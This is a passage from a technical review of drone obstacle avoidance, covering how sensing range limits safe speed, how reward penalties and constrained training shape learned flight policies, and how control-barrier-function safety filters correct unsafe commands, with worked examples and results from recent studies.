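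The trigger distance therefore has to grow with closing speed. The radar study sets it to R + v_c × τ, where τ is a time allowance that must be at least the latency plus the evasion time. Its drone could accelerate at up to 15 m/s², which makes the evasion time 0.33 s, and the median latency in indoor flights was 75 ms. The study used a much longer τ of 1.5 s. This made the trigger distance greater than the radar's detection range for the balls, so the drone could start a dodge as soon as it detected one. The long allowance caused no needless dodges in eight extra flights in which the balls passed at least 1 m away or moved away from the drone.

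A longer trigger distance cannot help if the sensor detects the obstacle too late. When the drone flew forward at a nominal 3.5 m/s instead of hovering, the critical distance for a tennis ball rose from 5.0 to 6.3 m, but the radar did not detect the ball any earlier. On one throw, the drone began to dodge when the ball was 5.95 m away, inside the critical distance, but still avoided it.

More powerful motors do not fully solve this problem either. The researchers recalculated the critical distance for their 20 indoor flights, assuming different accelerations. At 15 m/s², the dodge began early enough in 15 flights. At 50 m/s², it began early enough in 16, and in the other four it began too late, at 2.4 m or closer.

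They conclude that detection range matters more than latency. An event camera would process each set of readings about 10 ms faster, which shortens the critical distance by only 0.15 m at their highest closing speed of 14.6 m/s. But they also replayed recordings of 300 throws using only every third radar reading, which cut the rate from 100 to 33 readings a second. The number with an early enough trigger fell from 283 to 183, and the tennis ball accounted for most of the drop. Fewer readings probably give the radar fewer chances to detect a weak reflection, so a slow sensor can also have a shorter useful range.

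### Why useful range is shorter than nominal range

The sensing range to use in these formulas can be far shorter than the range on a data sheet. The radar chip in the study can in theory detect objects up to 250 m away, but the researchers' settings reduced this to about 14.6 m. In outdoor hovering tests, the drone started to dodge at average distances of 8.2 to 9.5 m, depending on the ball. Small non-metallic balls are hard for radar to detect, and a large metal object would reflect more.

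The camera on the test rig could not capture the ball in smoke or darkness. Radar worked in both, but smoke further reduced the average trigger distance for a tennis ball, from 2.9 m in clear light to 2.1 m, and the program triggered in only 70% of throws in smoke. Fog may affect each sensor differently, but Bansal and colleagues handle bad weather in a similar way, assuming a shorter range when a laser sensor may lose some of its returns.

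Noise limits the range of stereo cameras. Loquercio and colleagues defined their camera's range as the distance at which the uncertainty in depth reaches 20% of the depth, which gave 6 m for two lenses 10 cm apart. A tree that appears to be 6 m away may therefore be at 4.8 m, which reduces the safe speed for a drone that has to stop for it from 7.5 m/s to 6.5 m/s. Stereo error shrinks roughly with the square of distance as the drone approaches, so later images correct the estimate, but they may come too late for the drone to stop.

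Thin branches cause trouble for a different reason. A lidar measures distance with laser beams that spread out from the sensor. Beams one degree apart are about 10 cm apart at a distance of 6 m, and a thin branch can fit between them. Bansal and colleagues guarantee detection only if each side of the object is at least twice as wide as the largest gap between beams, so that two neighbouring beams hit it. If the gap is g degrees and the object is w metres wide, the guaranteed detection distance is

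D = 180w/(2πg)

With beams one degree apart, the guaranteed distance D is 2.9 m for a trunk 10 cm thick, which limits the example drone to about 4.6 m/s. For a 5 cm branch, D falls to 1.4 m and the speed limit to 2.6 m/s. For a 2 cm twig, D is 0.57 m, which is less than the safe distance of 0.6 m, so no speed satisfies the stopping rule.

Engineers therefore have to decide how small an obstacle the drone must be able to avoid. The formula is cautious, because one beam is often enough to detect an object. But the guarantee also depends on surfaces reflecting the laser. Bansal and colleagues exclude extremely transparent or absorbent surfaces, which could include clear windows.

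A camera cannot detect obstacles outside its field of view, however close they are. The depth camera that Loquercio and colleagues used covers about 90 degrees horizontally. Their drone failed twice in natural surroundings at 7 m/s, both times when it was rotating quickly and obstacles entered the view very late. For flights at 7 m/s and above, they tilted the camera up 30 degrees so that it would point forward when the drone leaned into fast flight. If the example drone had this mounting and leaned back 31 degrees to brake, its camera would point 61 degrees above the horizontal just as it approached the obstacle. Engineers can train a policy to avoid flying in directions outside the camera's view.

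Obstacles also hide other obstacles. If a drone flies round a trunk and another trunk comes into view 2.5 m ahead, the useful range is 2.5 m, however good the camera is. The example drone could stop in time only at 4.2 m/s or less. Some MPPI planners account for hidden regions when they choose a path.

### Navigating with three range sensors

In *Learning-Based Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance for a UAV Using Only Three Range Sensors*, Ranjbar Divkoti and Aguiar (2026) studied a drone with very large gaps in its view. Its sensors point forward, left and right, and each measures one distance along a narrow beam. In their example, a ball and a box are near the drone. The right-hand beam hits one part of the ball, so the drone detects only that part. The box lies between two beams, so the drone does not detect it.

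A drone can hit an obstacle that its forward beam misses. The simulated posts had a radius of 0.2 m, and the drone, a Crazyflie, extends about 0.075 m from its centre. If the beam is a thin line, it misses any post whose centre is more than 0.2 m to one side of the flight path, but the drone hits any post whose centre is within 0.275 m. In straight flight, the drone would therefore hit a post 0.25 m to the side without the forward sensor detecting it.

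The researchers partly make up for the gaps with memory. The drone keeps a small map centred on itself, spreads each reading over the surrounding area and lets old readings fade. A policy trained with PPO uses the map to choose how fast to turn. In simulation, the drone reached its target without a collision in 77% of runs when the map kept 10% of each old value at every step, and in 90% when it kept 95%. Spreading the readings helped about as much, since a very narrow spread also gave 77%.

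A second version of the method makes the drone weave from side to side when the policy would otherwise fly straight. This sweeps the three beams across a wider area but uses more energy. In crowded simulated areas, the new method succeeded in 94% of runs in a small space and 83% in a large one. The alternatives, which included other PPO policies and an MPC planner with the same sensors, succeeded in 79–90% and 62–71% respectively. The MPC planner was at a disadvantage because it treated each reading as an isolated point, so it underestimated the size of obstacles.

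The drone had no collisions in real flights across four scenarios, but the simulated drone flew at only 0.5 m/s. At that speed, the example drone needs just 0.67 m to stop, including its safe distance. The study also assumed that no moving obstacle would approach from behind. However, the drone always flew forward and could turn but not brake, which made the task harder. Even at this low speed, 17% of runs in the large crowded space failed, so memory and weaving did not remove the risk from sparse sensing.

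### Assuming an obstacle just out of sight

When a sensor detects nothing, the space ahead may be empty or the sensor may have missed an obstacle. Within the guaranteed detection distance, a drone can rule out obstacles of the chosen minimum size. Bansal and colleagues require the vehicle to assume that there is an obstacle just beyond that distance.

This rule limits speed even in open space. Suppose the example drone has a guaranteed detection distance of 3 m. It may often detect trees at 6 m, but it still has to stay below 4.8 m/s, even when its depth image is empty, because it might detect the next tree only at 3 m. If it detects a tree closer than 3 m, it has to use the actual distance and slow down further. It also has to allow for obstacles hidden behind a trunk or outside the camera's view.

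The limit also depends on how hard the vehicle can brake at that moment. For their air taxi, Bansal and colleagues estimated a worst-case braking rate of 1.34 m/s², with strong wind, a full load and two failed engines, and allowed at most 4.69 m/s² in good conditions. Always assuming the worst case makes every landing slow, so their controller continuously estimates the available braking and uses the lowest recent value. With this method, a simulated landing from 100 m took 34% less time when no obstacle was present, and none of their simulations ended in a collision. But if a sudden gust or engine failure reduces the available braking while the vehicle is flying at its limit, it will exceed the new limit until it slows down.

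A learned policy may also speed up between two safety checks. Phan addresses this for mobile robots with limited sensing by requiring each check to guarantee that the robot can still avoid a collision at the next one, whatever the robot does in between. Suppose a program checks the example drone 25 times a second. At 5 m/s, the drone needs 3.18 m to stop, but the policy could accelerate it towards the obstacle at 6 m/s² before the next check, so the program has to take over when the obstacle is 3.62 m away.

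## Training a policy to keep its distance

A safe distance affects a learned policy only if engineers build it into the training. Most put it into the reward, which means deciding how heavily to penalize a crash or near miss relative to a slow or unfinished flight. They can set the penalty themselves, or they can set a limit on unsafe flying and let the training program adjust the penalty until the policy stays within that limit. A policy that learns by imitation has no reward, so engineers have to change the teacher's flights instead.

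### Choosing the price of a collision

Suppose the example drone has to get past a row of trees. It can take a 4 m shortcut through a narrow gap, with a 10% chance of a collision, or a 6 m detour with a 2% chance. It can also hover where it is. Reaching the goal earns 10 points, each metre of flight costs 1 point, and a collision costs W points. To keep the sum simple, the drone pays for the whole route even if it crashes. The average scores are

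shortcut: 0.9 × 10 − 4 − 0.1W = 5 − 0.1W

detour: 0.98 × 10 − 6 − 0.02W = 3.8 − 0.02W

and hovering scores 0.

| Collision penalty W | Shortcut | Detour | Hovering | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.5 | 3.7 | 0 | shortcut |
| 50 | 0 | 2.8 | 0 | detour |
| 500 | −45 | −6.2 | 0 | hovering |

The shortcut is best when W is below 15, and hovering is best when W is above 190. These thresholds depend on how often the policy crashes, which changes during training, so engineers don't know them in advance. If an untrained policy crashes on half of its flights by either route, hovering is best at any W above 2.

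A fixed weight on the safety cost can be too low to prevent collisions or so high that the drone often fails to reach its goal. In *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation*, Tan, Krishnapur and colleagues (2026) trained the same simulated drone with three fixed weights. The simulator let the drone pass through obstacles, so with a weight of 4 it reached the goal on every flight despite colliding on 99% of them. With a weight of 16, it collided on 9% of flights and reached the goal on 68%. With a weight of 32, it collided on only 0.3% but reached the goal on just 19%.

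Engineers can also penalise hovering directly. In *Vision-Guided Outdoor Flight and Obstacle Evasion via Reinforcement Learning*, Dutta, Gupta and colleagues (2026) stop any training flight that reaches 40 seconds and score it −1. Reaching the goal scores 2 and crashing scores 0.08, so hovering until time runs out scores worse than crashing. To keep the drone away from obstacles, they count coming within 1.25 m of one as a crash. They also apply a mild penalty within 3 m, but a drone that spent all 40 seconds at 1.25 m would lose only about 0.09 points, so the strict definition of a crash probably matters more.

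The policy crashed in 8 of 1,000 simulated flights at a top speed of 1 m/s and in 110 of 1,000 at 6 m/s. It completed all 24 outdoor test flights among artificial pillars, at up to 3 m/s, on a drone about ten times as heavy as the simulated one.

### Penalties that start before contact

A penalty that applies only to collisions is zero whether the drone passes a tree at 1 cm or at 1 m. If shorter paths score better, training favours paths that pass very close to obstacles.

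Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, measured this effect on a simulated robot arm that had to reach past two pillars, each 3 cm in radius. With only a collision penalty, the arm passed 9.6 mm from the nearest pillar on average. Hao then added a graded penalty, ((0.08 − d)/0.08)², where d is the distance to the pillar's surface in metres. It is zero at 8 cm and grows to 1 at the surface. The average clearance rose to 47.9 mm, and the path became about 19% longer.

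The arm could not sense the pillars, so it had to memorise a route around them. Hao tested the extra clearance by thickening the pillars to a radius of 5.5 cm without retraining the policies. Those trained with the graded penalty still reached the target without a collision in 89% of attempts, compared with 10% for the other policies.

Raising the collision penalty did not reliably have the same effect. With the penalty at 25 times its original value, only one of ten training runs produced a policy that succeeded at least half the time with the thickest pillars, and at 50 times only two did. All 30 runs with the graded penalty passed this test. The graded penalty still needs a sensible weight. When Hao doubled the weight, three of ten runs never learned to reach the target.

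The danger at a given distance also depends on the drone's velocity. A closing-speed penalty multiplies the closing speed by (D − clearance)², where D is the distance at which the penalty begins. Suppose D is 2 m and the example drone is flying at 5 m/s with a clearance of 1 m. The penalty is 5 if the drone is heading straight for the trunk, 3.5 if it is heading 45 degrees to one side, and zero if it is flying past or away. *E2E-Fly* (2026), which trains quadrotor policies and transfers them to real drones, uses a penalty that grows with approach speed to make the drone brake in time, and a separate penalty for crashing.

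A policy may not need the velocity term. Li and colleagues penalised short distances and collisions, and found no additional benefit from including velocity in the reward for collision avoidance. They trained through a differentiable simulator, which traces a close approach back to the earlier commands that caused it, so the policy may already learn to slow down without the term.

### Slowing down near obstacles

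A closing-speed penalty costs nothing when a drone flies fast alongside an obstacle, even if it is drifting sideways towards something outside its camera's view. Azad, Huang and Li (2026), in *ClearNav*, add a penalty on speed in any direction:

speed × exp(−2(d − δ))

Here d is the clearance and δ is a distance the engineers choose. When d is less than δ, the penalty equals the drone's speed. At 5 m/s, the penalty is 5 within δ, about 0.7 one metre beyond it and 0.1 two metres beyond it. Two more terms discourage sideways flight and encourage the drone to point its camera towards where it is about to go.

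The researchers compared ClearNav with a baseline policy that lacked these three terms, using 18 simulated scenarios that neither policy had trained on. The scenarios differed in the number and shape of obstacles, arena size and commanded speed. Each policy made 2,304 flights, paired so that both faced the same obstacles, start and goal. ClearNav had a collision rate of 2.9%, compared with 8.2% for the baseline, and a success rate of 97.1%, compared with 90.3%. Its success rate was higher in 17 scenarios and tied in the other. In the scenario with the most tightly clustered obstacles, however, ClearNav had a higher collision rate than the baseline, 10.9% compared with 8.6%.

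ClearNav averaged 3.39 m/s and the baseline 2.24 m/s, so ClearNav did not reduce collisions simply by flying slowly. However, it had also trained with a wider range of commanded speeds, which weakens the comparison. Azad and colleagues therefore ran a control in four of the scenarios. They added only the speed-near-obstacles term to the baseline's reward and commanded both the baseline and the modified policy to fly at 2–4 m/s. Over 512 paired flights, the added term reduced the collision rate from 8.4% to 2.6%. The modified policy still flew faster, at 2.73 m/s against 2.04 m/s, so slower flight cannot explain the improvement. The control does not show how much the other two terms contribute.

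The same term made no measurable difference on the training distribution, where both policies succeeded on about 99% of flights. This test used scenes like those in the first stage of training, in an arena with walls but no other obstacles, so the term may have had little to improve.

Two training details affect how to interpret these results. The policies trained with a collision radius of 0.3 m but flew the tests with 0.25 m, which gave them a 5 cm margin. The training penalties also used the exact distance to the nearest obstacle in any direction, but the camera covers only 89 degrees, so a policy can be penalised for approaching an obstacle it cannot detect.

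### Setting a limit instead of a price

In constrained training, engineers state how much unsafe flying they will accept, and the training program looks for a suitable weight. Let J be the cost of flying slowly or roughly, C the safety cost and α the highest safety cost allowed. The program changes the policy to reduce J + λ(C − α), where the multiplier λ is the current price of unsafe flying. It also updates the multiplier:

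λ ← max(0, λ + η(C − α))

The constant η sets the size of each update to λ. While the policy exceeds the limit, λ rises and the penalty for unsafe flying grows. When the policy is within the limit, λ falls, and speed and smoothness have more influence on training. With η = 0.05 and α = 0.35, for example, a safety cost of 0.95 raises λ by 0.03, and a cost of 0.25 lowers it by 0.005. Researchers call this Lagrangian or primal-dual training.

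Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight Safe Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End UAV Navigation*, combined this method with PPO for a simulated drone that carries a small lidar. Their safety cost counts collisions and, once the drone is within a chosen distance of an obstacle, rises as it gets closer. In the densest forest, with 300 obstacles in a 40 m square, adding the constraint raised the success rate from 66% to 87%, even though the reward already included a collision penalty and a bonus for distance from obstacles. Training first in sparser forests raised the rate further, to 95%.

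The multiplier can overshoot. It keeps rising until the policy meets the limit, and by then it may be so high that the policy becomes overly cautious. The multiplier then falls, the policy violates the limit again, and training oscillates. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) reduces overshoot with an update that also depends on the size of the current violation and whether it is growing or shrinking.

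### Catching the worst moment of a flight

Zhang, Gao and colleagues limit the average safety cost per step. Because a collision may last only a moment, this average can stay low even when a drone collides. Tan and colleagues designed their constraint to avoid this problem.

The starting point is a cost for each step, based on the clearance s between the drone's centre and the nearest obstacle. Apart from some smoothing, the cost outside an obstacle is exp(−4s), which is 0.02 at a clearance of 1 m, 0.14 at 0.5 m and 1 at the surface. Inside the obstacle, the cost continues to rise but never exceeds 2.

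The upper bound on the cost let the multiplier settle. When the researchers used an unbounded cost, deep collisions raised the multiplier by large amounts, while safe flights lowered it only slightly, so it kept climbing throughout training.

A limit on average cost can penalise a safe flight rather than one with a collision. In one invented flight of 300 steps, the drone clips a trunk for 6 steps at a cost of 1 per step, and all other costs are negligible, so the average cost is 0.02. In another invented flight of the same length, the drone flies safely beside a wall for 100 steps at a clearance of 0.5 m and a cost of 0.14 per step, which gives an average of 0.045.

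Tan and colleagues replace the average with a log-mean-exp. For a flight of T steps with costs c₁ to c_T, it is

(1/κ) × ln[(exp(κc₁) + … + exp(κc_T))/T]

The exponential makes high costs dominate the sum, and the logarithm brings the result back to the original scale. As κ increases, the result moves from near the average towards the maximum. The researchers use κ = 20, which gives 0.80 for the flight with the collision and 0.09 for the safe flight, so a limit of 0.35 now separates them correctly. The exact maximum would also work, but then only the worst step would guide the training. Log-mean-exp also gives some weight to steps that were nearly as bad.

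The measure was tested on how well it distinguished recorded flights with collisions from those without. The score, known as AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen flight with a collision ranks as more dangerous than a randomly chosen flight without one, so guessing would score 0.5. Log-mean-exp scored 0.998, while the total cost over the flight scored 0.697.

The constraint still permits some collisions. The program combines the values of the 256 flights in each training batch with the same formula, but with κ = 5, which brings the result closer to an average. If five flights have a value of 1 and the other 251 have a value of 0.2, the combined value is 0.34, just within the limit.

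### What the convergence theorem assumes

Tan and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, their training method finds policies that meet the limit. The updates to the policy and the multiplier must shrink over time without stopping too soon, and the multiplier's updates must shrink faster than the policy's. The network's weights must stay within a bounded region. The most important condition is that whenever the policy is over the limit or close to it, some small change to the weights can reduce the safety cost. This rules out the case in which training gets stuck with an unsafe policy.

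The theorem guarantees only that, at any point in training, some later version of the policy will meet the limit to within whatever tolerance the engineers choose. Other versions may break the limit by more than that, so engineers still have to check the version they keep. In the experiments, the researchers chose step sizes that worked in a limited training time rather than ones that satisfy the theorem's conditions.

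### How the constrained policy flew

The trained policy flew at up to 1 m/s among four cylinders with a radius of 0.7 m. Its input included the position and radius of every obstacle, so it did not have to detect them. The results therefore test the training method without camera errors.

The researchers ran 10,240 simulated flights, all with an obstacle in the way. They compared their method with one that limits the total safety cost over a flight and one that uses the fixed collision penalty from *Back to Newton's Laws*. The last column of the table gives the minimum clearance kept by 95% of each method's flights, measured from the drone's centre. A negative figure means the centre was inside an obstacle.

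| Training method | Reached the goal | Collided | Clearance kept on 95% of flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict limit on total cost | 10.3% | 4.1% | 0.04 m |
| Loose limit on total cost | 97.7% | 92.8% | −0.66 m |
| Log-mean-exp limit | 100% | 0.44% | 0.02 m |
| Fixed penalty from *Back to Newton's Laws* | 100% | 0% | 0.67 m |

The well-designed fixed penalty was the safest method in these scenes. The log-mean-exp policy flew closer to the obstacles but had a 31% lower task cost, which measures how smoothly and accurately a policy follows the desired velocity.

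In this table, a collision means that the drone's centre entered an obstacle, so contact by a propeller alone does not count. The limit of 0.35 corresponds to a clearance of about 0.26 m from the drone's centre if the drone holds that clearance throughout the flight. In the tests, the log-mean-exp value averaged 0.57, so the policy did not meet its training limit. A flight with that value brings the centre to within about 0.14 m of an obstacle. The example drone, with a collision radius of 0.3 m, would have hit the obstacle. To use this policy safely, engineers would have to enlarge each obstacle by at least the drone's radius.

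The policy also flew a real quadrotor while an external camera system tracked the drone's position. The drone completed a circuit of 12 legs between four cylinders. Eleven legs were free of collisions. On the remaining leg, the drone's centre went up to 8 cm inside an obstacle's boundary.

### Learning recoveries from an MPC teacher

A policy can learn safe habits by imitating a careful teacher, but a careful teacher rarely gets into dangerous situations, so its flights contain few examples of how to escape them. In *Safety-Aware Imitation Learning via MPC-Guided Disturbance Injection*, Qiu, Ciftci and Bansal (2025) address this problem with MPC-SafeGIL, a method that pushes the teacher towards obstacles.

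The teacher is a model predictive control (MPC) program that flies a simulated Crazyflie and is given the position of every obstacle. At each step, a separate program uses model predictive path integral (MPPI) control to simulate 1,000 command sequences over the next two seconds and find the steering direction that keeps the drone farthest from the obstacles. It then pushes the drone's command in the opposite direction, by a random amount of up to half the largest possible command. The training data record the teacher's original command, so the policy learns to recover from the pushes rather than imitate them.

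The finished policy's only inputs were eight distance readings and the drone's velocity. In simulation it completed 73% of 100 flights, compared with 41% for a policy trained on undisturbed flights. On a real Crazyflie, with obstacles arranged as in the simulation, it completed 9 of 12 flights, and the other policy completed 3. Twelve flights is a small sample, but the finished policy did better in both tests.

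The ordinary policy backed away from an obstacle correctly, but kept flying backwards even after a clear opening appeared. Its training data had almost no examples of resuming forward flight, because the undisturbed teacher had seldom flown backwards.

Qiu and colleagues also tested Loquercio and colleagues' approach, in which the expert corrects the partly trained policy wherever it ends up. In a car-racing simulation, this did worse than plain imitation because the scripted expert gave poor commands when the car was far from its usual line. Pushing the expert worked better there. With a simulated four-legged robot, raising the maximum push from 30% to 70% of the largest command cut the collision rate from 37% to 19%. The researchers warn that if the push is too large, the expert can no longer recover and its flights become less useful as examples.

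### Obstacles of unfamiliar size

Many training scenes contain obstacles of similar size, while a real forest has both twigs and thick trunks. Hong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *CMRL*, trained a policy on cylinders 10–50 cm wide and tested it on cylinders from 1 cm to 5 m wide. Thin obstacles fill only a few pixels of a depth image, and a network can lose them when it compresses the image. Very wide obstacles hide the free space behind them, so a policy that reacts only to the latest image may keep switching which way it goes around them.

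CMRL handles thin obstacles when it compresses images. Before the policy learns to fly, one network learns to reduce each depth image to 64 numbers, and a second learns to reconstruct an altered image from them. In the altered image, every obstacle's outline is wider by an amount based on the drone's size, and its surface is half the drone's width closer. A thin pole takes up far more of this image than of the original, so the first network has to encode it in the 64 numbers. For wide obstacles, a memory network learns to reconstruct both the current altered image and the one from a second earlier.

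The table shows the success rates with and without these two additions.

| Version | Cylinders 1–5 cm wide | Cylinders 4–5 m wide |
|---|---|---|
| Neither addition | 26% | 39% |
| Altered images only | 63% | 57% |
| Memory only | 43% | 62% |
| Both (CMRL) | 77% | 79% |

The researchers retrained MAVRL, an earlier reinforcement-learning method, in the same simulator, and it succeeded on 30% of flights among the thinnest cylinders and 50% among the widest. CMRL's reward deducts a fixed 10 points for a collision but has no graded penalty for closeness to obstacles. Its advantage over the version with neither addition therefore comes from how the policy represents obstacles rather than from the penalties used in training.

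Even so, almost a quarter of its flights among the thinnest cylinders failed. In a real forest, the drone flew between tree trunks and poles about 2 cm thick at an average of 1.4 m/s. Hong and colleagues had first adjusted the image and memory networks with about 5,000 depth images from outdoor forest scenes, so the setting was not wholly unfamiliar.

### Outside the training scenes

A penalty or a limit shapes a policy's behaviour only in the scenes that training includes. Tan and colleagues made their test scenes harder by increasing the number of cylinders from four to eight and reducing the smallest gap between them from 1.4 m to 0.5 m. The fixed-penalty policy that had no collisions in 10,240 flights then reached its goal on only 58% of flights. The constrained policy reached the goal on 99% of the same flights, but on at least 5% of its flights the drone's centre went 19 cm or more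 into an obstacle.

Moving obstacles are even harder for a policy trained only with static ones. In 11 scenarios with moving obstacles, ClearNav collided on 26% of flights and its baseline on 36%, a difference that was not statistically significant with 24 flights per scenario. When obstacles crossed the drone's path at 5 m/s, the policy with only the speed-near-obstacles term succeeded on 33% of flights and the baseline on 38%. The term slows the drone near any obstacle, but the safest response to an approaching one may be to speed up and get out of its way.

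Some scene layouts can also require a skill that the policy lacks. Dutta and colleagues found that their policy had difficulty turning back from a dead end, which they attribute to its limited memory. A stronger collision penalty would not give the policy more memory.

Tan and colleagues suggest enlarging the obstacles in the policy's input to reduce the remaining violations, since this needs no retraining. But in their denser scenes, adding 19 cm to every cylinder's radius would narrow the smallest gaps from 50 cm to 12 cm. The policy would be navigating a course even less like the ones it trained on.

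## Correcting unsafe commands in flight

A trained policy can still command a dangerous manoeuvre, so engineers often place a safety filter between the policy and the flight controller to correct unsafe commands. Most drone filters use a control barrier function (CBF), a function of the drone's state that is positive when the drone is safe. The filter uses this function to calculate which commands will keep the drone safe.

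### From a distance rule to an acceleration rule

Suppose the policy commands an acceleration. Let r be the drone's position minus the position of a point on an obstacle, so that r points from the obstacle to the drone. Let v be the drone's velocity, a its acceleration and d the safe distance. A common barrier function is

B = |r|² − d²

B is positive when the drone is farther from the point than the safe distance. If the obstacle is stationary, r changes at the rate v, and differentiating B twice gives

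Ḃ = 2r·v

B̈ = 2|v|² + 2r·a

The dot product r·v is the distance to the point multiplied by the speed away from it, so Ḃ is negative when the drone is approaching.

The acceleration appears only in B̈, so the filter needs a condition on B̈ that stops B from ever becoming negative. Engineers derive it in two steps. They first require B to fall no faster than in proportion to its current value:

C = Ḃ + pB ≥ 0

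Here p is a positive constant. As B shrinks, so does the rate at which it may fall, so it can approach zero but never pass it. C depends on velocity, which takes time to change, so engineers apply the same kind of limit to C, with a second constant q:

Ċ + qC ≥ 0

Replacing C with its definition gives the second-order condition

B̈ + (p + q)Ḃ + pqB ≥ 0

*Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits* sets p and q to 2, which makes both coefficients 4. The condition is then

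2r·a ≥ −2|v|² − 8r·v − 4(|r|² − d²)

The drone's computer can calculate the right-hand side from current measurements, so the condition above is a linear limit on the acceleration a. The filter finds the nearest safe command by solving a quadratic program, which minimises a quadratic function under linear constraints. Here the function is |a − a_policy|², where a_policy is the policy's command, and the constraints are the condition above and the drone's acceleration limits.

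With one obstacle and enough acceleration available, the filter adds acceleration along r until the command meets the condition, and leaves the rest of the command unchanged. If a programmer reversed r without changing the signs to match, the filter would push the drone towards the obstacle.

The states in which B and C are both at least zero form the certified set. If the drone starts in this set and meets the condition at every moment, C cannot become negative, so B cannot either. The proof does not apply to a drone that starts outside the set, even if it is well beyond the safe distance.

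### The same distance at two speeds

Suppose the example drone is flying straight at a tree and its centre is 2 m from the bark. With a safe distance of 0.6 m, B is 4 − 0.36 = 3.64. At 1.5 m/s, r·v is −3, and the condition becomes

4a ≥ −4.5 + 24 − 14.56 = 4.94

where a is now the acceleration away from the tree. The drone has to brake at about 1.2 m/s² or more. The table gives the same calculation for 5 m/s, ignoring latency.

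| | At 1.5 m/s | At 5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Ḃ | −6 | −20 |
| C = Ḃ + 2B | 1.28 | −12.72 |
| Braking the filter requires now | 1.2 m/s² | 3.9 m/s² |
| Steady braking needed to stop at the safe distance | 0.8 m/s² | 8.9 m/s² |

At 1.5 m/s, C is positive, so the drone is in the certified set. If the policy commands the drone to accelerate at 2 m/s² towards the tree and 1 m/s² to the left, the filter replaces the forward component with 1.2 m/s² of braking and keeps the leftward component.

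At 5 m/s, C is negative and the proof no longer applies. The filter requires 3.9 m/s² of braking, but the drone would need 8.9 m/s² to stop in time and can brake at only 6 m/s². The filter's figure is too low because of the 2|v|² term. A drone flying in a straight line eventually moves away from any point it passes, and the formula counts this future distance even when the line goes through the tree.

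The required braking also falls as the drone gets closer. If the policy commands no acceleration, the filter stops braking about 1.3 m from the bark, while the drone is still flying at 4.7 m/s. Full braking from 2 m would still end in a collision, but at about 2.1 m/s. A filter should therefore check C as well, and start a fallback manoeuvre such as full braking when C is negative.

The certified set is also more cautious than the stopping rule. At 5 m/s, it includes the drone only if the tree is at least 5.1 m away, while the stopping rule requires 3.18 m. Larger values of p and q allow a faster approach but can require harder braking. When both are 2, the filter never requires braking above 6 m/s² for a head-on approach that starts in the certified set and within the 6 m sensing range. When both are 4, the set would include a drone flying at 3.6 m/s at a distance of 2 m, but the filter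 would require it to brake at 7.8 m/s².

### A filter on a fast learned policy

*High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) adds a filter of this kind to a policy trained with PPO. The policy turns a depth image and the drone's motion into thrust and a desired tilt 100 times a second. The filter converts this output to an acceleration, finds the nearest obstacle point in the depth data and solves the quadratic program in less than 0.4 milliseconds. The paper defines r as pointing from the drone to the obstacle, but its derivatives fit the opposite direction, so anyone rebuilding the filter should rederive the signs.

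The researchers also changed the reward in two ways. First, they rewarded progress along the shortest clear route to the goal, because rewarding a drone for reducing its straight-line distance can lead it into a U-shaped trap. They calculated the route from the training map with Dijkstra's algorithm. Second, they added a barrier penalty for approaching an obstacle too fast for the distance left. The penalty uses the first-order condition, with distance minus safe distance as the barrier, and they capped it to keep it from destabilising training.

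They tested each addition in eight unfamiliar simulated scenes, with 50 flights per scene at each target speed. A flight succeeded if the drone reached the goal area without a collision.

| Version | 3 m/s | 5 m/s | 7 m/s | 9 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line reward | 51.75% | 35% | 21.25% | 0% |
| Shortest-route reward | 62.25% | 67.75% | 56.25% | 43.75% |
| Shortest-route reward and barrier penalty | 84.5% | 94% | 52.25% | 37.25% |
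| Both, plus the filter in flight | 88.75% | 100% | 75% | 47.5% |

The filter raised the success rate at every speed, with the largest gain at 7 m/s. The barrier penalty raised it at 3 and 5 m/s but seems to have lowered it at higher speeds. At 9 m/s, the full system's success rate was only 3.75 percentage points higher than that of the policy with neither the penalty nor the filter, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In complex simulated scenes, the filter changed the policy's command in only 13% of control steps.

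Success at 5 m/s was no longer perfect in a larger benchmark. In 160 flights per speed across 16 scenes, the full system succeeded in 96.88% of flights at 3 m/s, 96.25% at 5 m/s, 73.75% at 7 m/s and 56.88% at 9 m/s. EGO-Planner, the map-based planner, succeeded in 71% at 3 m/s and less than 1% at 5 m/s. The policy from *Back to Newton's Laws* succeeded in 51% at a target speed of 9 m/s, but its actual speed levelled off near 3 m/s. The filtered policy averaged 7.58 m/s on its successful flights at that target.

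Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a larger fixed margin would work as well as the barrier penalty. They trained another policy with the static margin doubled to 0.4 m and a penalty for entering it. At 5 m/s, this policy succeeded in 87.08% of flights and kept an average distance of 0.89 m from obstacles, compared with 92.50% and 0.92 m for the policy trained with the barrier penalty. The researchers suggest that the larger margin closed off narrow gaps. The evidence is weak, because a difference of about five points could be chance in the 160 flights they report, and 87.08% of 160 is not a whole number of flights. The experiment also compares two ways of training, so it does not show how a larger margin would affect the filter.

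Success was lower at 3 m/s than at 5 m/s, which the researchers attribute mainly to stalling. A slow drone spends longer near dead ends, and the filter's correction can cancel a gentle forward command. However, the filter cannot be the whole cause. The policies trained with the shortest-route reward did worse at 3 m/s even without the filter, and adding the filter raised their success at that speed.

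### What "provably safe" covers

Zhang and colleagues say their filter restricts commands to a provably safe set, but more than half of the filtered flights at 9 m/s in the first test failed. The proof holds only under certain conditions, which fast flight among obstacles can easily break. The results do not separate collisions from stalled flights, so they do not show how often those conditions were broken.

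The drone must be in the certified set when the filter first detects an obstacle. With the example's coefficients, a drone flying straight at a tree at 9 m/s is in that set only if the tree is at least 9 m away. A tree that comes into view from behind another trunk may be much closer.

The drone must also be able to carry out the corrected command. The quadratic program in the paper has no acceleration limit, so it can return a command that the motors cannot produce. Even a feasible acceleration takes time, because the drone has to tilt first.

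The filter also considers only the nearest point in view, so a correction away from one tree can send the drone towards another, and obstacles outside the camera's view don't affect the command. In 100 simulated flights among dense moving obstacles, the drone succeeded in 64, and most failures involved obstacles that approached from a blind spot. It avoided a single obstacle moving at 0.5 m/s in all ten real flights.

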